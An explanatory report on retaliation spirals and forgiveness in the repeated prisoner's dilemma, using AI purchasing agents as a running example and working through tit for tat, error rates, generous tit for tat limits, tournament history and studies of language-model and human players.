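# Measuring retaliation spirals and forgiveness in long-running AI agent interactions

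## What is a retaliation spiral, and why measure it over a long time?

A retaliation spiral is a series of hostile moves between two parties that follows a single provocation, with each move answering an earlier one. Suppose two manufacturers use AI purchasing agents to handle their routine trade with each other every working day. One firm sends castings, the other sends finished valves, and each agent decides when its own firm's goods go out. For two months everything arrives on time. Then, on a Tuesday, a twenty-minute network fault holds up the first agent's dispatch order, and the castings arrive a day late. The second agent treats a partner the way the partner last treated it, so on Wednesday it holds back the valves. The first agent finds the valves missing and delays Thursday's castings. The delays can go on for weeks and hurt both firms.

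People behave in much the same way. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, 2002) describes a colleague who cannot answer an e-mail because the local network is down, and a correspondent who resolves, "Next time, I will make him wait as well". It also gives the example of the South Korean airliner that strayed over the Soviet Union. Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard, and Cold War tension then rose sharply for a short time.

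AI agents already negotiate supplier contracts and process purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that companies using Amazon's online shop for business software can now give an agent a budget and a set of rules and leave some purchases entirely to it. An executive Shao interviewed expects agents to take over more of the small, high-volume purchases, while people stay involved in deals worth millions. A quarrel could probably run longest in those small, frequent purchases before anyone checked.

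### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study such quarrels with the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same moment. To cooperate is to help the partner at some cost; to defect is to gain at the partner's expense. For the two traders, shipping on time is cooperation and holding goods back is defection. The customary payoffs, in points, are these:

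| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 for each | 0 for the agent, 5 for the partner |
| **Agent defects** | 5 for the agent, 0 for the partner | 1 for each |

In a single round, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. When the game is repeated, each player also has to consider that defecting now can lead the other to stop cooperating later.

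*On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) gives the general form of the prisoner's dilemma. With T for the temptation to defect alone (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the payoff of the exploited player (0), the game requires T > R > P > S. Theorists usually add a second condition, R > (S + T)/2, which ensures that steady cooperation earns more than taking turns exploiting each other. Two players who agreed to take turns would each average 2.5 points a round, or 25 over ten rounds, against 30 for steady cooperation. Both lose because a round of one-sided exploitation yields 5 points for the pair, while a round of mutual cooperation yields 6. With these payoffs, a log of alternating defections therefore records a loss for both players. If T were 7, taking turns would average 3.5 points a round, and the same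 log might record an arrangement that benefits both.

The second agent's copying strategy is called tit for tat: it cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Tit for tat won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He attributed its success to a few simple properties: it never defects first, it answers a defection at once, it responds only to the last move, and partners soon learn how it works.

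Axelrod also states when a player facing tit for tat can do no better than play tit for tat in return. The weight w that the player gives to the next round, relative to the present one, must exceed both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), which are 1/2 and 2/3 here. The 2/3 threshold comes from the temptation to defect every other round. Against tit for tat, defecting and then cooperating earns 5 now and 0 in the next round, while cooperating twice earns 3 + 3w, which is more than 5 only when w is above 2/3. For daily traders who expect to keep dealing with each other, w should easily be above 2/3.

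However, this argument holds only if every move comes out as the player meant it and the partner sees it correctly. Otherwise, two tit-for-tat players can fall into the echo, in which they take turns defecting after one slip and earn an average of 2.5 points a round. Permanent retaliation, or "grim trigger", fares worse. It cooperates until the partner's first defection and never cooperates again, so one misread move is enough to end its cooperation for good. In Axelrod's two tournaments it came 7th of 14 entries and 52nd of 62, and in the second it finished last among the 39 entries that never defected first. This was partly because its opponents could discover the threat only by provoking it.

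### Two ways for a move to go wrong

Wu and Axelrod (1995) observe in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that random errors in carrying out a choice are common in real dealings. Researchers call these execution errors noise, and use the same word for misperceptions. In an execution error, an agent makes a different move from the one it intended, and can see what it did. In a misperception, the agent makes the move it intended but its partner misreads it, and the agent doesn't know that this has happened.

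The Tuesday fault was an execution error because the castings left late, as recorded in the first agent's own dispatch log. It would have been a misperception if the castings had left and arrived on time but the fault had kept the delivery receipt out of the second agent's system until the next day. Either way, the second agent sees a late delivery and holds back the valves.

The two versions differ in what the first agent can infer on Wednesday, when the valves fail to arrive. After an execution error, it can trace the missing valves to its own late dispatch, accept the delay as a fair response, and ship on time on Thursday. After a misperception, its records show no fault of its own, so the missing valves look like an unprovoked attack. A remedy that relies on an agent recognising its own mistake can therefore work after an execution error but not after a misperception. A remedy that overlooks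 some defections, whatever their cause, does not require the agent to recognise a mistake.

The distinction between execution errors and misperceptions also matters to anyone reconstructing the dispute afterwards. After an execution error, both firms' logs record the same agent as late first, but after a misperception, each firm's log records the other firm's agent as the one that started it. A researcher with only one firm's log could not tell which kind of error had occurred.

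Experiments have not always separated execution errors from misperception. Van Lange and colleagues mention the distinction in a footnote but don't use it. They define noise as a gap between intended and actual outcomes that the actor knows about and the partner does not. That is close to an execution error, so their results with human players are weaker evidence about misperception. They also distinguish harmful errors from lucky ones, in which the partner gets more than the actor meant to give. They expect harmful errors to do far more to start a quarrel, because people tend to blame a bad result on the other person's character or intentions and overlook the circumstances.

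### Language-model agents and long-running dealings

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, describes agents as systems that can plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (2026) adds memory as a defining property, alongside planning and tool use. A purchasing agent's tools would let it do things like place an order, message a supplier or look up stock.

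Memory matters most for retaliation, and in these agents it is usually text. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the surrounding software has to write the past into each new prompt. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses the usual layout. Its prompts give the rules and payoffs, list what both players did in every earlier round, and then ask the agent to choose between two options labeled with neutral letters such as J and F. An agent can respond to a defection only if the prompt includes it, and a very long list shows it month-old defections at every decision.

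A long-running interaction has many rounds, the same partner throughout, and a stored record that carries over from one round to the next. It helps if neither side knows which round is the last. Affonso told the models that they would play ten rounds, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth, when no punishment could follow. Daily traders seldom know which round will be their last. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) comes closer to their situation. Its games last thirty rounds, but the prompt mentions only a good chance of another round.

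*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) may be the longest test of this kind among language models so far. The researchers let agents play the same opponents for up to 500 rounds and told them that each round would very probably lead to another. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. As the visible history grew, cooperation declined in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. They propose that one stray defection draws a retaliation, and the written record of both then stays in the prompt for many rounds and influences later choices. They note that most earlier work stopped at about ten rounds, which can hide such effects. All the agents in a game were copies of the same model, whereas two firms that trade may well use different models.

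### Immediate and slow outcomes

Anyone who tests an agent before letting it trade wants to know how it will behave later. Psychologists who design hiring tests have long had the same problem, and they call the later result the criterion. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), defines a criterion as an outside measurement used as a standard for evaluating something, and lists absenteeism, staff turnover and job performance as common examples. A criterion outcome is the later, real result that a test should predict and that researchers use to judge the test.

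The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) uses an invented example to show how a test is judged against later ratings. Four hundred people take a test, and their employer later rates their work. Of the 100 with low scores, 47 turn out to be unacceptable at the job, compared with 2 of the 100 with high scores. The correlation between score and rating is 0.40, which the National Research Council considers fairly ordinary in practice. Even a strong correlation proves little if the rating is poor.

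The American armed services had this problem. For years they checked their aptitude test against grades in military training, because those grades were credible, reasonably reliable and easy to get. But the grades came mainly from written exams and left out much of the practical side of a soldier's job, a gap psychologists call criterion deficiency. The services therefore began a project to measure performance on the job itself. Even this better measure only approximated what Robert Thorndike in 1949 called the "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal of selection or training.

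For trading agents, the counterpart of the training grade is whether the agent cooperates on the move after its partner defects, which a researcher can observe within seconds. Short tests measure immediate outcomes like this. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses ten-round games, with thirty runs per condition, and its main measure is the overall cooperation rate. Affonso also uses mostly ten-round games and computes a forgiveness rate, which is how often a model cooperates immediately after its partner defects.

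The outcome that corresponds to job performance is how long the quarrel lasted. One can count the retaliatory defections before mutual cooperation returns (spiral length) or the rounds or days until it returns (recovery time), but the quarrel has to end before either can be measured.

A score has predictive criterion validity if it predicts performance in real use (*Measurement Without Validity*, 2026). AI evaluators often don't check for this. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) reviews 28 documented deployments of generative AI and finds "temporal collapse", the mistaking of short-term performance for lasting capability, in six of them. For example, students finished more exercises with a chatbot's help but didn't learn more that they could use elsewhere. These cases concern human skills, so they don't show whether the same mistake occurs when the outcome is conflict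 between two AI agents.

An agent's first response to an attack may not be enough to predict how long a quarrel will last. An agent that will make peace after two days and one that never will can both retaliate on the next move. The length of the quarrel depends on everything both agents do after that.

In Affonso's data, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 4.5% of its partners' defections and Google's Gemini 3 Flash after 0.3%. The Claude figure is rough because it rests on a single game for each pairing. If each model's chance of forgiving stayed the same from round to round and its partner kept defecting until forgiven, Claude would take about 22 rounds on average to forgive and Gemini about 333. For agents that trade once every working day, that is a month compared with more than a year. A ten-round game would usually end before either model forgave. The assumption of a constant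 chance may well be wrong, given what Liu and colleagues found about long histories, and only a record of long quarrels could correct it.

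## How does one wrong move start a long exchange of retaliation?

The table below shows two tit-for-tat agents, A and B, that cooperate until something goes wrong in round 3. On the left, A makes an execution error. On the right, B misperceives A's move. C means cooperate, D means defect, and A's move is listed first.

| Round | Execution error | Points (A, B) | Misperception | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
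| 2 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 3 | D (meant as C), C | 5, 0 | C (read as D), C | 3, 3 |
| 4 | C, D | 0, 5 | C, D | 0, 5 |
| 5 | D, C | 5, 0 | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 6 | C, D | 0, 5 | C, D | 0, 5 |

After the execution error, A copies B's cooperation in round 4 while B copies A's defection, so B defects alone. In round 5 each copies the other again, so A defects alone. After the misperception, the first actual defection is B's retaliation in round 4. The two games are identical from that round on, so someone who started watching then could not tell which mistake had occurred.

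Nothing in tit for tat ends this echo. The defection keeps going back and forth because both agents are correctly copying each other's last move. Hutter (2023) points out in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a single error ends mutual cooperation at least until the next error.

### How the problem came to light

An echo appeared in Axelrod's first tournament, which he reported in 1980. One entry, JOSS, submitted by the Swiss mathematician Johann Joss, was a variant of tit for tat. It always defected after the other player defected, but it cooperated only 90% of the time after the other player cooperated. JOSS was designed to make these extra defections, but tit for tat responds to them the same way it responds to mistakes.

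In the game Axelrod described, tit for tat and JOSS cooperated for five moves, and on move 6 JOSS made one of its random defections. Tit for tat retaliated on move 7 and JOSS on move 8, and they kept alternating, with JOSS defecting on even moves and tit for tat on odd ones. On move 25 JOSS was due to cooperate but made another random defection. From then on both programs defected on every move, each in response to the other's last defection, until the game ended at move 200. Tit for tat finished with 236 points and JOSS with 241, whereas each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

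The second random defection caused most of the damage. If the first echo had run undisturbed to move 200, tit for tat would have scored 500 and JOSS 505.

Hutter traces the general point about single errors to a 1981 article by Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton. At least one contestant in the second tournament, Otto Borufsen, had prepared for the problem. According to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), his entry behaved much like tit for tat but had extra rules for escaping from alternating defections and from mutual defection. It came third. Neither tournament included random errors, so the extra rules were needed less often than they would have been in a noisy one.

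Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit for tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels", and that some unconditional generosity can repair it. In 2012 Axelrod wrote that he wished he had seen the flaw earlier.

Knight and colleagues have since measured how noise would have affected the second tournament. They got the surviving Fortran programs running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times without noise. Tit for tat won 63% of the replays. When they gave every move a 1% chance of being flipped, tit for tat lost first place and its cooperation rate fell from 92% to 70%. The average cooperation rate across all programs fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program ranked tenth, ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues concede that the noisy rerun is a little unfair, because many contestants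 would have added a way to correct errors if the rules had mentioned them.

A tournament also mixes tit for tat with dozens of other programs, some of which stop an echo of retaliation or never start one. To see how bad retaliation gets between two agents that both respond in kind, it is better to study the pair on its own.

### Why the average falls to 2.25 points

Suppose each player tries to copy its partner's last move but fails with some small probability ε, either because it misreads that move or because it makes a different move from the one it intended. Both errors produce a wrong copy, so the same mathematics covers both.

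When two tit-for-tat players meet, A's move in round 3 becomes B's move in round 4, which becomes A's move in round 5, and so on. B's move in round 3 is copied back and forth in the same way, starting with A's move in round 4. The game therefore consists of two strands of copies that never affect each other. Each strand carries either cooperation or defection, and an error switches it from one to the other. If both strands carry cooperation, both players cooperate in every round. If only one carries defection, they take turns defecting. If both do, both players defect in every round. JOSS's defection on move 6 switched one strand, and its defection on move 25 switched the other.

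Errors switch a strand from cooperation to defection as often as they switch it back. After enough rounds, each strand is as likely to carry defection as cooperation, regardless of how it started. The four possible combinations of the two strands are then equally likely.

The same result follows from a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next round depend only on the present state. Here the state is the pair of moves that A and B have just made. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, works out the probabilities for two tit-for-tat players who sometimes misread each other. With an error rate of 1%, they are as follows:

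| This round (A, B) | Next round: C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C, C** | 98.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| **C, D** | 0.99% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 0.99% |
| **D, C** | 0.99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| **D, D** | 0.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 98.01% |

The 98.01% is 0.99 × 0.99, the chance that both players copy correctly. The 0.99% is the chance that one particular player errs and the other doesn't, and the 0.01% is the chance that both err.

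Each column, like each row, adds up to 100%, so if the pair is equally likely to be in any of the four states now, it will be equally likely to be in any of them next round. Errors can eventually take the pair from any state to any other, so this is the only long-run balance, and the game approaches it from any starting point. The columns add up to 100% at every error rate, so the balance is the same whether the error rate is 1% or one in a million.

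In the long run, then, each player averages (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points a round, the same as two players who choose their moves by tossing coins. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) gives this average for an infinitely repeated game in which players slip when carrying out their moves. By the paper's formulas, two players who always try to cooperate, but slip 1% of the time, average 2.99 points. The slips themselves therefore account for only 0.01 of the 0.75 points lost relative to full cooperation, and the other 0.74 is lost because the players answer every defection with another.

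Szabó and Fáth derive the same figure in *Evolutionary games on graphs*. They consider players who cooperate with probability p after the partner cooperates and with probability q after the partner defects. When both players use the same p and q, their long-run cooperation rate is q/(1 − p + q). For tit for tat with errors, p is 1 − ε and q is ε, which gives ε/(2ε), or one half. The error rate cancels out, so its size doesn't affect the result. Without errors, p is 1 and q is 0, so the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined, and the outcome depends on how the game began. Two error-free players who start by cooperating average 3 points forever, but even a tiny error rate eventually lowers their average to 2.25.

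### A worked example with a 1% error rate

The table of probabilities, unlike the long-run average, shows how long any one spiral lasts. While the pair is at peace, there is a chance of about 2% in each round that one player or the other makes an error and starts the echo, so peace lasts about 50 rounds on average.

The alternation continues until another error occurs. The chance of that is again about 2% per round, so the alternation also lasts about 50 rounds on average. If the new error turns an intended defection into cooperation, it cancels the first error and both agents cooperate again. For the trading agents of the previous section, this could happen if one of them meant to hold back a shipment but the goods went out on time anyway. If the error instead turns an intended cooperation into defection, both agents start to defect in every round. The two outcomes are equally likely.

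Mutual defection also lasts about 50 rounds, until another error turns one of the strands back to cooperation. This normally returns the pair to alternation, with the same even odds as before. Mutual defection almost never gives way directly to peace, because both players would have to err in the same round.

These figures give the average recovery time, m, counted from the start of the alternation. The pair alternates for 50 rounds. Half the time it then recovers, and half the time it goes through 50 rounds of mutual defection and returns to alternating, with m rounds still to go. So m = 50 + ½(50 + m), which gives m = 150. The exact figure from the table is 150.5. Games in Axelrod's second tournament lasted 151 rounds on average, so two tit-for-tat players with this error rate could easily have spent most of a game recovering from a single slip.

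Spiral lengths vary widely around the average. Half of all spirals end within 94 rounds, but about 26% continue past 200. For agents that trade once every working day, 150 rounds takes about seven months, and more than a quarter of spirals would last longer than nine months.

All this assumes that errors occur independently, but real faults may not. Suppose the network fault in the trading example had delayed the castings on both Tuesday and Wednesday. On Wednesday the second agent holds back the valves in response to Tuesday's delay, and the castings are late again. The fault has now switched both strands, so the pair skips the alternation and goes straight into mutual defection. From there, returning to peace takes 200 rounds on average.

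### Why fewer errors do not help in the long run

Making the agents more reliable makes spirals rarer but also longer, because the pair depends on further errors to get out of one. Suppose better software cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. Peace then lasts about 500 rounds on average instead of 50, but the average recovery time grows from 150 rounds to about 1,500, which is about six years of daily trade.

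For any small error rate ε, peace lasts about 1/(2ε) rounds and recovery takes about 3/(2ε), so the pair is in conflict for three quarters of the rounds. Lowering the error rate lengthens both periods but doesn't change that share.

It does help if the relationship ends before the long run arrives. Geritz's formula covers games of limited length. If δ is the chance that another round follows the present one, two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating average, with the usual payoffs,

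¼ × [9 + 4(1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − 2ε)) − (1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − 2ε)²)]

points a round. With no errors, the bracket comes to 9 + 4 − 1 = 12, and the average is 3. As δ approaches 1 and the game gets longer, the last two terms shrink to nothing and leave 9/4, or 2.25. In between, the formula gives these averages:

| Average length of game | 1% error rate | 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 2.91 | 2.99 |
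| 100 rounds | 2.53 | 2.91 |
| 1,000 rounds | 2.29 | 2.53 |
| 10,000 rounds | 2.25 | 2.29 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth has almost exactly the same effect as making the game a tenth as long, because the outcome depends roughly on how many errors occur during the game. Geritz notes that when errors are rare, two tit-for-tat players spend most of their time in mutual cooperation. This doesn't contradict Molander's result, because Geritz holds the length of the game fixed as errors become rarer, while the 2.25 describes a game that never ends.

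Tit for tat would look like an excellent strategy in a study that covered only a few rounds. In a ten-round game with a 1% error rate (the top row of the table), there is an 83% chance that neither player miscopies a move, and the average score is within a tenth of a point of the score for perfect cooperation.

A researcher can plant a defection in an early round instead of waiting for an error. This gets around the rarity of spirals but not their length. At an error rate of 1%, only about 9% of spirals would end within ten rounds of the planted defection, and at 0.1%, only about 1% would. Ten rounds of unbroken alternation would follow in 82% of games at the higher error rate and 98% at the lower. Pairs of agents with these two error rates would therefore look nearly the same, although the first would take 150 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation and the second would take 1,500.

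A tit-for-tat pair with a 1% error rate would go through only two or three full cycles of peace and conflict even in games as long as the 500-round ones Liu and colleagues ran with language models. At a 0.1% error rate, a full cycle takes about 2,000 rounds, so most 500-round games would not contain one.

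## How does generosity end the cycle, and what does it cost?

An echo between two tit-for-tat agents ends only when another error happens to cancel the one that started it. Generous tit for tat can end the echo without another error. It cooperates in the first round and whenever its partner has just cooperated, and after a defection it cooperates with a fixed probability g. It is ordinary tit for tat when g is 0 and always cooperates when g is 1.

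Suppose both purchasing agents play this way and the castings leave late on Tuesday. On Wednesday the first agent ships on time because the valves arrived on time the day before. With probability g, the second agent overlooks the late castings and ships on time too, which ends the echo. Otherwise it holds the valves back, and on Thursday the first agent may overlook that defection. In every round of an echo, exactly one agent is responding to a defection, so each round ends the echo with probability g.

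Each round has probability g of ending the spiral, so peace returns after an average of 1/g rounds, counted from the provocation, just as a die takes an average of six throws to show a six. Every round except the last contains one retaliation, so the mean spiral length is 1/g − 1. With g = 1/3, that is three rounds and two retaliations on average. The tit-for-tat pair with a 1% error rate took about 150 rounds.

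The calculation assumes no further errors, but a 1% error rate hardly changes the result. Even if both agents are defecting in every round, mutual cooperation returns after an average of 4.2 rounds when g is 1/3, compared with 200 for the tit-for-tat pair. At that level of generosity, about 98% of echoes end within ten rounds, so a ten-round test would be long enough to observe nearly all of them ending. With g = 0.05, only 40% would end in that time.

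A firm usually chooses only its own agent, so its generous agent may face a partner that plays strict tit for tat. Cooperation can then resume only in every other round, when the generous agent is responding to a defection. With g = 1/3, recovery takes five rounds on average if the partner's agent defected first and six if the generous agent did.

Generosity works the same way after a misperception, because neither agent has to work out who started the quarrel, or whether anyone did.

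Over a very long game with a 1% error rate and g = 1/3, two generous agents average about 2.97 points a round with execution errors and 2.98 with misperceptions, while two tit-for-tat agents average 2.25. Reducing the error rate also improves the generous pair's long-run results, which it didn't do for tit for tat. By Szabó and Fáth's formula, cutting the execution error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the generous pair's cooperation rate from 97% to 99.7%.

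### How generous can an agent afford to be?

A higher g ends quarrels sooner, so an agent would want to forgive as often as it can without making defection profitable for its partner. Molander showed in 1985 that some generosity is possible without any risk of exploitation. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, he arrived at a figure of one in three by trial and error. The Austrian mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund later gave the same figure for generous tit for tat. The general limit is

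g ≤ min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Each term rules out one way of taking advantage of the agent. The term (R − P)/(T − P) applies to a partner that always defects. It earns T when the agent forgives and P when the agent doesn't, which averages P + g(T − P). This average stays at or below R, the reward for steady cooperation, as long as g is no more than (R − P)/(T − P). With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this limit is one half.

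The term 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) deals with a partner that repeatedly defects once and then cooperates until mutual cooperation resumes. Each defection earns the partner T − R, or 2 points, more than cooperating would have. When the partner cooperates in the next round, the agent retaliates with probability 1 − g, leaving the partner with S instead of R. The expected loss is (1 − g)(R − S), or 3(1 − g) points, which offsets the gain only if g is at most 1 − 2/3, or one third.

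The lower of these limits applies, so g can be at most 1/3 with the usual payoffs. At that value, two generous tit-for-tat agents recover after an average of three rounds and two retaliations, which is the fastest they can recover without inviting exploitation.

Akin (2013), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that in an endless game without errors, if neither of these two partners can average more than R, no other strategy can, however long its memory.

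Akin's proof also gives a reason to keep g slightly below the limit of 1/3. At exactly 1/3, a partner that defects every other round averages 3 points, the same as if it had cooperated throughout, so it has no reason to stop. The generous agent averages only 2.17 points against it. With g slightly lower, defecting also reduces the partner's own average.

The limit on generosity is also lower when the game may end soon, because a partner who defects may never face retaliation. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) finds a limit of this kind for such games, where cooperation is an equilibrium exactly when generosity is at or below the limit. If δ is the chance of another round, the argument about a single defection gives g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)). For games that last ten rounds on average, δ is 0.9 and the limit falls from 0.33 to 0.26. At δ = 2/3 it reaches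 zero, which matches Axelrod's threshold for tit for tat.

### What a persistent defector gains

The table gives average points per round in a long game without errors. Steady cooperation would earn each side 3.

| g | Mean recovery time (rounds) | Mean number of retaliations | Partner that always defects | Generous agent facing that partner | Partner that defects every other round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
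| 0 | never | no end | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 2.65 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 | 0.67 | 3.00 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

Each extra 0.1 of generosity gives a constant defector another 0.4 points a round and lowers the agent's own score by 0.1. At g = 1/3, the defector earns more than twice what it would get from tit for tat. Cooperating would still earn it more, so a partner that calculates correctly will stop defecting. But a partner may defect because of a faulty rule, or because its owner wants to outdo a competitor, and then the agent keeps losing points. When g is below 0.6, defecting every other round earns more than defecting every round, and it also looks more like the behavior of an honest supplier with occasional problems.

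Forgiveness that follows a fixed pattern is easier to exploit than random forgiveness. Tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Discover reports that it would have won Axelrod's first tournament if anyone had entered it. Someone entered it in the second, and it came 24th because some other programs defected every other round, which never triggered its retaliation. Those programs could average 4 points a round against it, while it averaged 1.5.

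People can adjust to a forgiving opponent too. In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies*, 41 West German adolescents each played three games of 100 rounds against a computer that used one of two probabilistic versions of tit for tat. The best reply differed between the versions, and the players' cooperation rates shifted as self-interest would predict. But the players cooperated more when the experimenters hinted at how the program worked, even where defecting would have earned them more.

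A forgiveness rate is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Suppose one agent plays generous tit for tat with g = 1/3, and another cooperates at random in a third of all rounds. Both have a forgiveness rate of 33%. They differ only after the partner cooperates, when the generous agent always cooperates and the random one still does so only a third of the time. An agent that always cooperates has a forgiveness rate of 100%, and so does one whose software never registers that the castings were late.

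A researcher therefore also has to test whether the agent can be provoked. One planted defection isn't enough, because generous tit for tat would forgive it a third of the time and tit for two tats would always forgive it. Three planted defections in a row would provoke tit for two tats every time and generous tit for tat in 26 cases out of 27. An agent that repeatedly cooperates throughout such a run is probably either unconditionally cooperative or unaware of the defections, and a persistent defector could score 5 points a round against it.

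### Tournaments with errors

Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a computer tournament to look for strategies that do well when noise makes a partner's behaviour hard to monitor. Tit for tat did rather poorly. The strategies that did well were mostly generous, meaning that they cooperated more than their partners did. This definition is broader than forgiving with a fixed probability, so the result supports generosity in general more than any particular value of g.

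A tournament result also depends on who enters, as the two placings of tit for two tats suggest. The 1993 article *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* aimed to study the problem without relying on a particular set of entrants. It found that, under imperfect monitoring, there is a sharp trade-off between how cooperative a strategy is and how well it resists exploitation.

Nowak and Sigmund ran into this trade-off in 1991, when they simulated a population of 100 strategies that differed at random in how readily they forgave. Strategies that scored well multiplied and the others died out. The population kept ending up in constant defection. Adding tit for tat, even as little as 1% of the population, reversed the result. Defectors still dominated for about 100 generations, until they had nearly wiped out the players they could exploit. Tit for tat then spread at the defectors' expense,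 and more generous strategies in turn replaced it. Generous tit for tat could not have started this process by itself, because it needed tit for tat to reduce the defectors first.

*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) analyses a simpler version mathematically, with only constant defectors, near-tit-for-tat players and generous players. In this version, the population's possible equilibria change with the degree of generosity. A value of g that suits a market of mostly reciprocal agents may therefore not suit one that exploiters have already entered.

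### How people handle known errors

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) provides the most detailed evidence on human players. At a Harvard laboratory, 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so games averaged about eight rounds. In the main treatments, the computer introduced execution errors by reversing one intended move in eight. Players knew the error rate, and the computer told them when it had changed their own move but not when it had changed their partner's.

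A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained between 3 and 8, depending on the treatment. Fudenberg and colleagues measured leniency as the share of players who kept cooperating after the partner's first defection, and forgiveness as the share who, having answered a defection with defection, went back to cooperating in the next round. This forgiveness measure is looser than what this report calls a return. It includes cases in which the partner had already gone back to cooperating, so even ordinary tit for tat can count as forgiving.

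They also estimated which strategies people were using and simulated what each would earn per game against that mix of players:

| Benefit to partner ÷ cost | Leniency | Forgiveness | Always defect | Tit for tat | Tit for two tats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 29% | 15% | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 63% | 18% | 8.53 | 8.71 | 8.69 |
| 2.5 | 67% | 33% | 11.33 | 14.64 | 14.65 |
| 4 | 66% | 32% | 21.04 | 29.01 | 29.67 |

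(For leniency at a ratio of 1.5, the paper gives 17% in one place and 29% in another.)

At a ratio of 1.5, constant defection was the only equilibrium and earned the most, and more lenient versions of tit for tat earned less than stricter ones. At a ratio of 2, constant defection did about as well as the average player. The best strategy in use there, with 9.03 points, was a lenient form of grim trigger that tolerated one round of defection but defected forever after two in a row. In that treatment, it helped to overlook a first defection but not to make peace after a second. Strategies that did both earned the most only at ratios of 2.5 and 4.

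The limit on g supports the same conclusion. In games of this form, both of its terms equal 1 − cost/benefit, which is 1/3 when the benefit is 1.5 times the cost and 3/4 when it is 4 times the cost. Frequent errors and the chance of the game ending lower the limit further, and when the benefit is only 1.5 times the cost, they rule out any generosity.

Tit for tat earned nearly as much as tit for two tats even where cooperation paid best. In games of about eight rounds, an echo doesn't have time to do much damage. The short games also limited what Fudenberg and colleagues could learn about slow reconciliation, so they considered only strategies that forgive within three rounds or never.

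Players were more lenient when there were errors. With a benefit four times the cost, leniency was 42% without errors, 77% when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 66% when it reversed one in eight. Many players wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time.

Players seem to have shown most of this leniency by counting defections rather than by playing generous tit for tat, and many retaliated only after two or three in a row. A player who always overlooks a first defection and never a second can have the same overall forgiveness rate as one who overlooks half of all defections at random, so leniency and return need separate figures. Counting also left players open to exploitation. At ratios of 2 and above, strategies that opened with a defection to take advantage of lenient partners would have earned slightly more than any strategy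 in use, but nobody seems to have found them.

### Generosity and trust

Van Lange and colleagues recruited 205 people and analysed the results of 184. In each of 53 rounds, a participant could give any number of coins up to ten to a partner, for whom each coin was worth twice as much. The partner was a program posing as a person. It gave back either exactly what it had last received or one coin more. In the conditions with noise, the computer took two coins off a gift on eight occasions.

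Suppose a participant also copies exactly and an error cuts a gift from ten coins to eight. With a strict partner, the gifts that follow from it stay at eight, and the next error can cut them to six. A partner that adds a coin responds with nine, the participant copies the nine, and the partner then gives ten again.

The results fit this account. With the strict partner, participants gave an average of 7.63 coins without noise and between 4.60 and 5.47 with noise. With the generous partner, they gave 6.77 without noise and between 6.30 and 6.81 with noise. The difference between the two partners without noise was not statistically significant.

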